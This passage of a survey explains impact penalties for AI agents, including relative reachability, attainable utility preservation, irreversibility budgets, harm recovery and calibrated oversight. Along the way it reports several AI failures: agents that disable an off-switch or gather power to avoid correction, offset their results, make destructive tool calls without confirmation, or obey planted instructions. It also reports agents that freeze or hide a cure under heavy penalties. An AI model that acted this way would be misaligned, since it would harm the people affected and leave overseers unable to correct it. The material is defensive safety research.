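Unreachability gives both routes the maximum penalty for moving the box, so the agent took the shorter one and pushed the box into the corner. It did this with all three baselines (the starting state, inaction from the start and stepwise inaction), and its scaled performance was 0 each time, the same as with no penalty. With relative reachability or attainable utility, its scaled performance was close to 1 for every baseline. These two measures give the corner route a higher penalty than the longer route because pushing the box into the corner makes every state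 with the box elsewhere unreachable.

A badly chosen weight didn't cause the failure. The researchers tried eight weights and kept the best, and a larger weight adds the same amount to both routes, so it can't change which one scores better. The success of relative reachability is weaker evidence, because the grid contains only one box and one choice. The result shows that the measure can rank a small irreversible change below a larger one, but not what happens when the task has already used up most of the scale.

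Across the Sushi, Vase and Box environments together, the best results came from relative reachability and attainable utility with the stepwise baseline, and from undiscounted relative reachability with a baseline of inaction from the start.

### A bonus for tasks nobody has set yet

Krakovna and colleagues argue in their 2020 paper that lost states matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks the vase on its way across the room, it can't carry out a later request to put flowers in the vase.

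The *future-tasks method* treats the current task as the first of two. The second task is unknown and starts from whatever state the first leaves behind. Each possible future task is to reach one particular goal state, which earns a reward of 1, and every state is equally likely to be the goal. The designer has to specify the possible later tasks but doesn't have to define what a side effect is.

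In the basic version, the agent in state s receives a bonus of

β × D × the average over all goals g of Reach(s, g)

The weight β sets how much the future task matters compared with the current one. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that, because the method treats 1 − γ as the chance that the current task stops at any step. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, the future-task reward would be the same as the older reward for reversibility.

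The bonus rewards an agent for keeping tasks possible even when they would have become impossible had the agent done nothing, which is why the agent took the sushi from the hungry person. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues add an imaginary second agent that did nothing during the first task. Both agents then pursue the same goal, and the reward arrives only once both have reached it. In a deterministic environment, if the real agent needs n steps and the imaginary one needs n′, the future task is worth γ^max(n, n′).

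Suppose γ is 0.9 and the idle agent needs 2 steps, so the task is worth at most 0.81. If the real agent's actions have put it 5 steps from the goal, the task is worth 0.59. Getting within 1 step would raise this only to 0.81, because the idle agent still needs 2. If the idle agent can never reach the goal, the task is worth 0 whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by interfering.

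Relative reachability gives the same incentives here. The agent that is 5 steps away incurs a penalty of 0.81 − 0.59, or 0.22, for that goal. The bonus and the penalty always add up to 0.81, so maximising one is the same as minimising the other. Krakovna and colleagues claim this equivalence only for the deterministic case. The future-tasks method is therefore more a justification for relative reachability than a new way of ranking plans, and it also puts little weight on the hundredth vase.

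Krakovna and colleagues set the weight, β, to the highest value at which the agent still completes its current task. Finding that value is simple enough in a grid world, where a researcher can retrain the agent as often as necessary, but searching for it outside a simulation is still dangerous.

In the grid worlds used by Krakovna and colleagues, the reversibility reward failed to prevent side effects when the current task required an irreversible action, while the future-tasks method with a baseline prevented them. Some conference reviewers at first worried that the evaluation relied on grid worlds, simple rewards and determinism, but the response and proposed changes satisfied them. None of this shows how the method would work in a real kitchen.

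Reachability also leaves out most of the effort and damage a later task would involve. The discounted version counts the steps to a state, but a single step might destroy something valuable. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding a term for such damage. In robotics, *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) estimates the expected cost of later tasks directly. Suppose a robot has to put block A on a red region now and block B on a blue region later. A planner that accounts only for the first task puts a third block on the blue region, and the robot has to move it again before it can place B. The anticipatory planner puts the third block on a white region instead, which takes slightly more effort at first. Both plans are reversible, so undiscounted relative reachability would not distinguish between them.

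### Too many states, all counted alike

Exact relative reachability works only in very small worlds. The method from Krakovna and colleagues stores an estimate of the reachability between every pair of states and updates it as the agent moves around. A world with ten vases and two positions has 2,048 states and about 4 million pairs. A room described by 30 independent yes-or-no facts has more than a billion states and about a billion billion pairs.

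The estimates also start at 0 for any two different states and rise only when the agent finds a way from one to the other. The impact score is therefore least reliable where the agent has explored least, because the agent calculates no loss from making a state unreachable if it never discovered how to reach that state from the baseline.

An agent can save computation by learning to reach only a representative set of states, but that set can miss the state that people care about. The future-tasks method can also save computation by sampling goals at random, and its implementation uses a single neural network to estimate the value of many goals.

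In a large world, an agent can also rarely return to exactly the same state. Krakovna and colleagues therefore define a version of reachability that gives partial credit for getting close. The agent earns e^(−δ) in a state at distance δ from the target, which is 1 at the target, about 0.61 at a distance of 0.5 and about 0.05 at a distance of 3. At PocketOS, the deleted database could not be restored exactly, but Crane's team could rebuild something similar from an old backup and payment records. With partial credit, the deletion would be penalized less than one that left nothing to rebuild from. But this brings back the problem of defining a distance between states, which nobody has solved outside simple simulations.

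Counting all states equally leads to strange scores. Suppose a robot can put a paper cup in any of nine places or crush it, so the cup has ten possible conditions, and a fresco on the wall is either whole or ruined. Crushing the cup puts nine-tenths of all states out of reach and scores 0.9, while ruining the fresco puts half of them out of reach and scores 0.5. Crushing the cup scores higher only because the cup can be in more places.

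Krakovna and colleagues propose giving each state its own weight, perhaps learned from human feedback, since people care much more about being able to reach some states than others. If the state with a crushed cup and a whole fresco has a weight of 91 and each of the other 19 states in this example has a weight of 1, ruining the fresco scores about 0.91 and crushing the cup about 0.16. Weights can therefore correct the ranking, but someone has to supply them, and they express what people value, which low-impact researchers had hoped to leave out.

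### Whose options count

Relative reachability and the future-tasks method both measure what the agent itself can still do. Naiff and Goel call such measures *indexical* because the score depends on whose abilities the designer considers. A tall robot that puts a mug on a high shelf has lost nothing, since it can still get the mug, but a shorter person may no longer be able to reach it.

The example comes from Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, who measure what a plan does to everyone who uses the same space. They work in *classical planning*, an older branch of AI in which a state is a list of true facts. Each action adds some facts and removes others, and a planner searches for a series of actions that makes the goal facts true. They define three kinds of side effect:

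- A *fluent side effect* is any fact that the plan changes although the goal didn't ask for it. (A fluent is a fact that can change.)
- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's existing way of reaching a goal stops working, even if it could find another way.

To score a plan's goal side effects, the designer pairs agents with goals they might have and gives each pair a weight. The plan's score is the total weight of the pairs in which it makes the goal impossible for the agent to achieve.

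In the wildlife example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaves oil on every square it touches, and animals can't cross the oil. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals, so it scores 3. The truck can also clean up to three squares as it goes. A plan that uses cleaning lets the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain but still blocks the wood, so it scores 1. Its policy score is 2, because the raccoon also has to change its planned route.

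If each weight is the probability that a particular agent will act next with a particular goal, the plan with the lowest score is the one most likely to leave the next agent's goal achievable. A designer could also give weight to goals that nobody is expected to choose, to preserve people's freedom to choose them.

Counting goals instead of complete states also keeps the penalty per vase from falling as more vases break. If the list contains a separate goal for each vase, such as "this vase is whole", breaking one vase adds a penalty of 1 and breaking a hundred adds 100. Goals can have different weights, such as 50 for preserving a fresco and 1 for preserving a paper cup. But a robot can destroy anything missing from the list without penalty. Klassen and colleagues themselves warn that a robot protecting the listed goals could disrupt others.

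Klassen and colleagues used an ordinary planner in their experiments. After the acting agent reaches its own goal, the planner has to check off each listed goal. This adds no penalty if the other agent can still reach the goal, and a penalty equal to the goal's weight if not. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty is then the one with the fewest weighted goal side effects. They ran this on the wildlife example and on versions of three standard planning problems, and compared the results with plans that ignored side effects.

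| Problem | Plan | Facts changed | Goals blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife | Ordinary | 17 | 3 |
| Wildlife | Fewest facts changed | 13 | 3 |
| Floor tiling, first version | Ordinary | 6 | 0 |
| Floor tiling, first version | Fewest facts changed | 2 | 1 |

The planner that protected goals blocked one goal in the wildlife problem and none in the floor-tiling problem. Changing as few facts as possible made no difference to the animals, and in the floor-tiling problem it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. These two small cases show that a plan can change less of the world without leaving other agents more options, though they don't show how often this happens.

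The extra search to protect goals raised planning time from about half a second per problem to between 14 and 97 seconds. The method considers only what other agents could do immediately after the plan, and it assumes that nobody else acts during the plan. It also needs a list of facts detailed enough to include, for example, whether a vase is broken.

### Irreversible actions by software agents

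A software agent can't list every state of a company's computers, so recent work uses simpler labels. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool by its effect on the world. Some tools only compute or read something, some make changes the agent can correct later, and *destructive* ones make changes it can't take back. The labels depend on consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients may read it, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox.

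Under the rule for destructive tools, the agent must propose the action and wait for the user to confirm it. In a simulated office, a small open model with 4 billion parameters made 94 destructive calls without confirmation over 498 tasks. It asked before about two-thirds of deletions but rarely before sending something. Training on examples removed almost all such violations with the tools the model had practised on, but the habit of asking carried over only partly to unfamiliar tools. Results from one small model are poor evidence about the much larger models that companies use.

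The labels take little work to produce, but like unreachability, they don't measure how large an effect is. Deleting a draft and deleting a company's live database are both labeled destructive, so both lead to the same request for confirmation.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, propose instead to score each action by the loss likely to remain after refunds, repairs and cancellations. To allow for uncertainty, the score is high enough to cover the loss in 95% of cases. Software outside the agent assigns the score, adds it to a running total shared by all of an organisation's agents, and refuses any action that would take the total over the limit. If the software can't identify an action, it uses the highest score that might apply.

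The shared total matters because agents often react to the same event. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulate 50 purchasing agents for a company that will accept at most $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a day. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000. The company can recover 75% of an order's value on average, but each order counts against the loss budget at 52% of its value. A $15,000 order therefore uses $7,800 of the budget, which is enough for about 32 such orders a day.

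A warning that prices are about to rise then prompts all the agents to buy at once. When software checked each agent's orders only against that agent's own limits, the fleet exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48. With the shared budget, no run exceeded the limit.

The scores are additive, so the hundredth order counts as much against the budget as the first, and splitting a large transaction into small ones doesn't help an attacker much. In one test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces. The individual limits let all of it through, but the budget allowed only $459,000, however small the pieces were.

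The simulated budget also allowed only 14% of the purchases in the rush, and routine orders then had to wait until the budget was renewed. The guarantee depends on accurate prices. When prices were half what they should have been, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. When the rush cut the recoverable share from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded it in 59% of runs, while the running total still appeared to be below the limit.

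To check whether real agents act alike in this way, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. About 22% of tool calls had effects outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message. These calls aren't all irreversible, because they include creating and updating records, which an agent can often undo. Which effect occurred depended more on the task than on the agent. When researchers had planted a malicious instruction in a shared resource, it produced the same external effect in an average of 84% of the runs that encountered it. This supports the assumption that one trigger can set off many agents.

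### Recovering after harm

Reachability depends on whether someone could repair the damage, but not on whether they will or how well. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) study the repair itself, defining *harm recovery* as getting from a harmful state to a safe one in a way people would approve of.

In one of their scenarios, an agent has posted a spreadsheet of sensitive employee data in a company-wide chat channel. It deletes the message, checks who still has access to the file, shares it in the right channel and tells the people concerned. The resulting state is safe but differs from the original, because anyone who read the spreadsheet in the meantime still knows what was in it. Undiscounted unreachability therefore gives the clean-up the same score as leaving the file in the company-wide channel. Giving partial credit for getting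 close to the original state would reward the clean-up.

Li and colleagues built a set of 50 such tasks, called BackBench, and tested a system based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Before acting, the system wrote ten recovery plans, and a small model trained on human judgements picked one. According to a statistical model fitted to people's choices, they would prefer the system's repairs to those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone 67% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how much damage either system's repairs undid, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that some damage can't be undone. They also assume that something else has already detected the harm.

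People compared 1,130 pairs of recovery plans and tended to favour quick, narrowly targeted repairs over thorough ones. But when two people judged the same pair, they agreed only slightly more often than chance, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues attribute the low agreement to real differences in what people value. If so, state weights learned from average human feedback would describe a typical preference that many of the people affected don't share.

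## Scoring a plan by how it changes what the agent could achieve

Relative reachability counts the states an agent can still reach. A broader approach measures how well the agent could still pursue various goals. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) call their version *attainable utility preservation*. The designer picks some *auxiliary rewards*, which are reward functions used only to measure impact. For each one, the agent estimates the *attainable utility*, which is how much of that reward it could collect if it took a particular action now and then pursued only that reward. An action has a high impact score if these estimates differ greatly from those for the null action.

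Turner and colleagues treat reward design as a process of trial and correction. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, its designers can rewrite the reward and try again, but if it breaks expensive equipment, a better reward comes too late to prevent the damage. The agent should therefore preserve its ability to earn the corrected reward. Nobody knows that reward yet, so the agent preserves its ability to earn the auxiliary rewards, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to earn the correct one.

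### The penalty and its scale

The impact score of an action a in state s is

R(s, a) = (the sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|) / (the sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary reward i if the agent takes action a, and ∅ is the null action. The top of the fraction adds up the sizes of the changes, whether gains or losses. The bottom, called the *scale*, is the total the agent could attain after doing nothing. At each step, the agent receives the task reward minus μR.

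In an invented example, a workshop robot has one auxiliary reward for stacking crates and another for painting panels. If it does nothing, it could earn 4 from the first and 6 from the second, so the scale is their sum, 10.

| Action | Attainable utilities | Total change | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null action | 4, 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Small change: use some of the paint | 4, 5 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Gaining power: take over the other machines | 9, 12 | 11 | 1.1 |
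| Destruction: wreck the workshop | 0, 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

The scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. If a designer multiplied both rewards by 100, every total in the table would be 100 times as large, but the impact scores would stay the same.

The scale still leaves some arbitrary choices. If the designer adds a constant to both rewards that raises all the attainable utilities by 10, the changes stay the same but the scale rises to 30, so using the paint scores only 0.033. Turner and colleagues also allow the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action instead, which avoids this problem. If using the paint were the mild action, the three scores would be 1, 11 and 9.

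The scale also grows with what the agent can already do, so a powerful agent gets a smaller penalty than a weak one for the same change. Once the robot controls the other machines, its scale is 21, and an action that changes the total by 1 scores about 0.05 instead of 0.1.

If rewards are never negative, an attainable utility can't fall below 0, so a loss scores at most 1, even if the plan destroys everything. Gains have no such limit, so taking over the machines can score higher than wrecking them.

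### Why gains count as impact

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because the designers have to remain able to correct the agent. Nobody minds if the agent gets better at the correct task, but Turner and colleagues point out that one that avoids correction, for example by hiding in the factory, could collect more of almost any reward. Counting losses alone would leave that action unpenalized. In the workshop, it would give the takeover a score of 0, lower than the score for using some paint.

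Money, machines and access to computers are useful for most goals. If an action raises the agent's attainable utility for many unrelated rewards, the agent has probably gained power over its surroundings, whatever its task is.

The drawback is that useful improvements also count as impact. Suppose the robot repairs a broken conveyor and its attainable utilities rise to 6 and 9. The repair scores 0.5, five times as much as using the paint. Krakovna and colleagues warn that penalizing gains can deter an agent from desirable changes more than penalizing losses alone would. Lowering the penalty's weight would make the repair worthwhile, but it would also reduce the penalty for the takeover.

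### Random rewards

The auxiliary rewards don't have to include the correct reward, or even resemble it. In their experiments, Turner and colleagues gave each state a random number between 0 and 1 as its reward.

Turner and colleagues argue that this can work because the ability to achieve different goals depends on the same things. Someone who goes hiking can no longer get to the airport quickly. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and breaking a machine interferes with making any of its products. An action that makes many goals harder to achieve probably does the same to the correct one. In one of their grids, five random rewards were enough to prevent the side effect. If the goals had been unrelated, they would have expected to draw an enormous number of rewards before one resembled "don't have side effects".

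In a small world, a few random rewards can be enough to detect an action that cuts off many states. Under a random reward, every state is equally likely to be the best one, so an action that puts half of all states out of reach has a 50% chance of cutting off the best one. With five random rewards, the chance that the best state for every reward stays within reach is 1 in 32.

Scoring a loss sensibly is harder than detecting it. Suppose that delay doesn't matter, that the agent would go to the best state it can reach and stay there, and that each state's value is a random number between 0 and 1. The best of m reachable states is then worth m/(m + 1) on average. In the earlier room with a paper cup and a fresco, the robot can reach 20 states at first, for an average of 0.952. Ruining the fresco leaves 10 states and lowers the average to 0.909. Crushing the cup leaves 2 states and lowers it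 to 0.667, so it scores more than six times as high as ruining the fresco. Relative reachability also ranked the two the wrong way round, but its scores were closer, at 0.9 for the cup and 0.5 for the fresco.

In the room with ten vases and 2,048 states, breaking the first vase lowers the average by only 0.0005, because the robot can almost always find another state nearly as good. Breaking the last vase lowers it by 0.13. Relative reachability has the opposite fault, since it penalizes breaking the first vase heavily and the tenth hardly at all.

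So a penalty based on purely random rewards depends on how many states an action removes, and in a large world it may barely change in response to serious damage. Turner and colleagues speculate that a few auxiliary rewards somewhat relevant to the task would be enough when the agent can't observe everything. They imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. In a more ambitious job, it could reuse what it learned as auxiliary rewards, so it would be penalized for disturbing vases, making a mess or interfering with equipment.

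Attainable utility still requires some human judgement, because somebody has to specify which tasks the agent might later pursue. Lindner and colleagues count this as a drawback.

### Five tests in small grids

Turner and colleagues tested their method in five small grids, each of which offers the agent one side effect to avoid:

- *Options*: pushing a crate into a corner on the way to a goal.
- *Damage*: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
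- *Correction*: disabling an off-switch.
- *Offset*: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- *Interference*: stopping a pallet that is on its way to a person.

The agent can move in four directions or do nothing, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. Completing the task earns 1 point. The researchers subtracted 2 points for the side effect, but the agent never observed this deduction.

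The basic agent learned by trial and error, without a model of the grid. It used 30 random auxiliary rewards, a weight of 0.67 and a discount factor of 0.996. It explored at random for 4,000 episodes and then mostly followed its best estimates for another 2,000. The other versions of attainable utility used the values this agent had learned, but planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

The full version combines the stepwise inaction baseline, penalties for both gains and losses, and forecasts of what happens if the agent does nothing after its action. An *ablation* is a test that changes or removes one part of a method at a time to find out what that part contributes.

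| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attainable utility | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Learned without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Baseline of inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
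| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The baselines caused the same faults as in Krakovna and colleagues' experiments. The agent stopped the pallet when the baseline was the starting state, and put the vase back when the baseline was inaction from the start. The agent without a model failed Correction because it compared attainable utilities only one step ahead, and most of the effect came later.

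Penalizing losses but not gains changed the result in only one grid, Correction. The tests therefore support penalizing gains to keep an agent from avoiding correction, but none of them included a chance to take over machines or gather resources.

These results also don't show that attainable utility is better than relative reachability. The relative reachability agent used inaction from the start as its baseline and did not penalize gains. Turner and colleagues credit the better results to the stepwise baseline and the penalty on gains, and they expect that the relative reachability agent would have passed all five tests with both.

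Attainable utility needs less computation than exact relative reachability. With 2,048 states, exact relative reachability needs about 4 million pairs of states, while attainable utility with 30 auxiliary rewards and five actions needs about 300,000 estimates.

With a low discount factor, the auxiliary values depended so much on the agent's immediate surroundings that just moving incurred a large penalty. In Options, the agent caused side effects again when the penalty weight was small.

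At any weight μ above 1, the agent never finished a task by reaching the goal. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which no auxiliary reward is attainable, so finishing has an impact score of 1, the same as total destruction. The agent's net reward for finishing is 1 − μ, or 0.33 at the default weight.

### One formula for reachability and attainable utility

Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility as two cases of a *value-difference* formula:

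R = the sum over x of w_x × f(V_x(b) − V_x(s))

Each x is a source of value, and V_x(s) is how much of that value the agent could get starting from state s. The baseline state is b, w_x is the weight on each source, and f is the rule that turns a difference into a penalty.

| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of value | Every state | Every auxiliary reward |
| Value of a source | How reachable the state is | How much of the reward the agent could obtain |
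| Weight of each source | 1 / number of states | 1 / number of rewards |
| Differences that count | Losses | Losses and gains |

The choice in the last row is independent of the others, so a designer could penalize gains in reachability, or only losses in attainable utility. With each reward in the workshop weighted 1/2, penalizing only losses gives the small change a penalty of 0.5, the takeover 0 and the destruction 4.5. Penalizing gains as well raises only the takeover's penalty, to 5.5.

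Attainable utility can also reproduce reachability. Suppose each state has its own auxiliary reward, which is 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else, and the agent can't reach that state twice in the same episode. The attainable utility of that reward is then the discounted reachability of the state.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove another connection. Suppose the agent can reliably get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and a reward pays between 0 and 1 per step. The reward's attainable utility then differs between the two states by at most

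(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and k = 3, the bound is 2.71, and the most the agent could ever collect is 10. The bound is therefore 0.271 of the maximum, which is also the unreachability score for a state 3 steps away. So a change that the agent can quickly undo has a small penalty for every possible auxiliary reward.

The bound covers what the agent could do, so it doesn't measure whether a change is good. Lindner and colleagues object that side effects can be harmful, neutral or beneficial, and that a penalty based only on their size doesn't distinguish among the three.

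### A larger test in SafeLife

When Wainwright and Eckersley introduced the SafeLife levels, they wrote that attainable utility needed more research before anyone could use it in large, changing environments. Turner and colleagues tried it in SafeLife the following year. The earlier grids had dozens of states and SafeLife has billions, so giving every state its own random number was no longer practical.

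They generated a single auxiliary reward in three stages:

1. An agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw.
2. The researchers used these records to train an *autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Theirs compressed each view of the board into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward.
3. A second network spent a million steps learning how much of this reward the agent could attain.

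The agent then trained on its task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps. The penalty's weight rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1, which gave the agent time to learn the task before side effects were penalized heavily. The penalty averaged the changes in attainable utility without dividing by a scale. Side effects again meant damage to green patterns.

The agent had to create grey cells in marked areas in three of the tasks and remove red cells in the fourth. One of the grey-cell tasks also had objects that produced yellow cells at random. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

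| Task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalized agent's | Task reward compared with the unpenalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy | 28% | Higher |
| Create grey cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells, random yellow cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

The penalty reduced side effects in all four tasks, but by widely varying amounts. Turner and colleagues chose their settings on the easy grey-cell task, which had the largest reduction, and then used them in every task. They also tested each agent on the boards it had trained on. Results depended on which boards the generator produced. In a separate run of the easy task with different boards, just over half of the side effects remained under the same settings, and the agent earned 98% of the reward.

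Wainwright and Eckersley's simpler penalty, which counts every cell that differs from the starting state, protected the green cells surprisingly well. On the boards without random yellow cells, the agent with this penalty caused about as many side effects as the agent with attainable utility in one task and fewer in the other two, although it always earned less reward. Little changes on those boards unless the agent changes it, so counting changes is a good way to estimate damage. On the board with yellow cells, the agent with the simpler penalty usually earned no reward. That task is the best evidence for attainable utility, because the agent had to work in a world that kept changing without it.

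Turner and colleagues suggest that one auxiliary reward was enough because destroying patterns lowers attainable utility for most rewards. Two of their results fit this explanation less well. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random formula for turning the board into a number, side effects fell by about half on the board with yellow cells but only slightly in the other tasks. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards also worked worse than using one, although more rewards had helped in the small grids. They didn't know why. Inaccurate estimates may be part of the reason, since auxiliary rewards based on more detailed summaries of the board were harder to learn.

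The higher task reward also needs explaining, because a penalty can't improve on the best possible policy for the task. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty acted as a hint that helped the agent learn faster. Larger penalty weights removed this benefit. The agent became more cautious at a weight of 0.5 and stopped moving at higher weights.

The penalty affects only what the agent has learned by the end of training, so the agent can still do serious damage while it trains. The penalty may also miss harm far from the agent, since it depends on the agent's own abilities. If a robot that never needs clean water poisons a river, its attainable utilities may hardly change.

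### Letting observed harm set the weight

In both of these methods, the designer has to choose the weight in advance. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati propose *Calibrated Collective Oversight*, which adjusts the weight while the agent is working. They also replace attainable utilities with scores from several *evaluators*. An evaluator can be a smaller language model, a safety check or anything else that gives an action a number. The impact score is

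R(s, a) = the sum over i of |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where qᵢ(s, a) is evaluator i's score for action a. The formula has no scale, because the weight adapts to the size of the scores.

This makes the method practical for language-model agents, since nobody has to estimate what the agent could attain under a set of other rewards. But the reason for penalizing gains no longer applies. A gain in attainable utility may mean that the agent has become more powerful, while a higher score from an evaluator may just mean that the action is better. If two evaluators each give the null action 6 points, an action that gets 9 from both has the same impact score, 6, as an action that gets 3 from both.

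After each action, the system observes a harm ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

new μ = μ + η(ℓ − α)

The target α is the average harm the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With both at 0.1, a fully harmful action raises the weight by 0.09 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.01, so the weight holds steady when one action in ten is fully harmful and the rest are harmless. During a long period without harm, the weight keeps falling, and the agent may take more and more risks until it does some harm. The system therefore keeps harm near the accepted rate rather than minimizing it.

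Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions, average harm is at most

α + ((μ* − μ₀)/η + 1) / n

Here μ₀ is the starting weight and μ* is the threshold above which the null action scores best in every situation. The proof has two steps. First, the total change in the weight equals η times the amount by which total harm has exceeded the target. Second, the weight can't rise far above μ*, because above μ* the agent does nothing and causes no harm, so the weight falls. Total excess harm therefore has a fixed limit, and that limit divided by the number of actions shrinks as the agent takes more of them.

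With μ* = 1, a starting weight of 0 and η = 0.1, the extra term is 0.11 after 100 actions and 0.011 after 1,000. The bound holds for any series of situations, even one chosen by an adversary. If the system learns of harm up to D actions late, the bound rises by D/n.

Poor evaluators weaken the guarantee. Suppose a harmful action can be worth up to 6 points more to the agent than doing nothing. If the evaluators' scores for every harmful action differ from those for the null action by at least 12 in total, a weight of 0.5 prevents all harm. If the difference can be as small as 0.1, the weight may have to reach 60, and the agent can do a lot of damage before the weight gets that high. No weight can stop a harmful action with an impact score of 0, so the proof assumes that every action except the null action has some penalty.

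It also assumes that the null action is harmless, but doing nothing can crash the car on the winding road. After a crash, the update would raise the weight, making the agent even more likely to do nothing at the next bend.

### Text games and a grid with seasons

Overman and Bayati tested the method on two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which some choices involve lying, stealing or hurting people. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions by how useful they were in the game, and five evaluators running the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The games have no null action, so the researchers substituted the action with the fewest ethical violations. They counted only violations above that minimum as harm, which made the substitute harmless by definition.

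The table gives averages over 10 runs of 100 steps for each game.

| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the substitute null action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

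Violation rates were close to every target, and the small excess at the 5% target is within what the bound allows for such short runs. The 15% target did not noticeably reduce reward in *Hero of Kendrickstone*, but it reduced reward by about a fifth in *Pendragon Rising*. Overman and Bayati also report violation rates close to their targets in coding tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent.

The games are a good test of whether the weight settles where it should, but a weaker test of the evaluators. The system already had to count the violations in every available action, using Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, to find the substitute null action. Even without evaluators, a rule that picked the most useful action among those with the fewest violations would have caused no harm by this measure. In real use, an operator may find out about harm only afterwards, if at all.

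A separate grid test compared the method with attainable utility at a fixed weight. An agent crossed a grid of 120 squares inhabited by eight species, which were common in summer and scarce in winter. Entering an occupied square counted as harm. The evaluators' scores were attainable utilities for protecting each species, so the two methods differed only in how they set the weight.

When both methods caused harm on about 23% of steps, the adjustable-weight agent earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent earned 62. In a 70-step winter trial, the fixed-weight agent once waited 33 steps in a row, while the adjustable-weight agent never waited more than 12. The adjustable-weight agent did more harm that winter, 55 against 19, but less in summer, 61 against 88. Overman and Bayati think this is the right tradeoff because the agent also explored much more in winter, though someone who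 wanted as little harm as possible in every season would disagree.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that an average rate of harm is a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes. One disaster in 10,000 actions is well within a 1% target, and it counts as a harm of at most 1, however bad it is. The weight also rises only after the harm has happened, which is too late if the damage is permanent. They therefore recommend monitoring individual actions for such risks as well.

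## Allowing the wanted effects without the harmful ones

If an AI cures cancer, people notice that they feel better, hospitals earn less and the population rises. None of this would have happened if the AI had done nothing, so a penalty on all change also penalises these effects. Arbital makes the same point about the pink cars. Their owners will see the new colour and some will gasp. These reactions differ from the baseline, but they are also more or less the purpose of the job.

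A penalty of this kind favours plans that earn the task value but change very little. Suppose the task value is 1 as soon as the AI has found a working cure. Giving the cure to hospitals has an impact score of 5, and locking the formula in a drawer has a score of 0.1. If the penalty weight is 0.1, the net scores are 0.5 for the hospitals and 0.99 for the drawer. The drawer scores higher at any positive weight, because both plans have the same task value and the drawer has less impact.

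A designer could fix this case by making the task value depend on patients recovering. The AI would then have a reason to deliver the cure, but it would still gain by cancelling the consequences of the recoveries. In Yudkowsky's example of offsetting, the AI kills people to keep the death rate steady. In the car example, it could lower its impact score by interfering with people's eyesight so that nobody notices the pink.

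The conflict gets worse as the task gets more important. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that does one job in a larger plan to stop another AI from turning everything into paperclips. If the plan works, a great many galaxies will be different from how they would otherwise have been. That difference could outweigh everything else in the impact score, or give the AI a reason to do its job in a way that probably won't work.

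### Exempting whatever follows from success

Exempting every consequence of completing the task from the impact score would exempt harmful effects along with harmless ones. If the task is to paint cars pink, the exemption would cover people noticing the pink cars. But if the AI used paint made of self-replicating machines, the exemption would also cover the paint continuing to replicate after the cars are pink, because that too is a consequence of the finished job.

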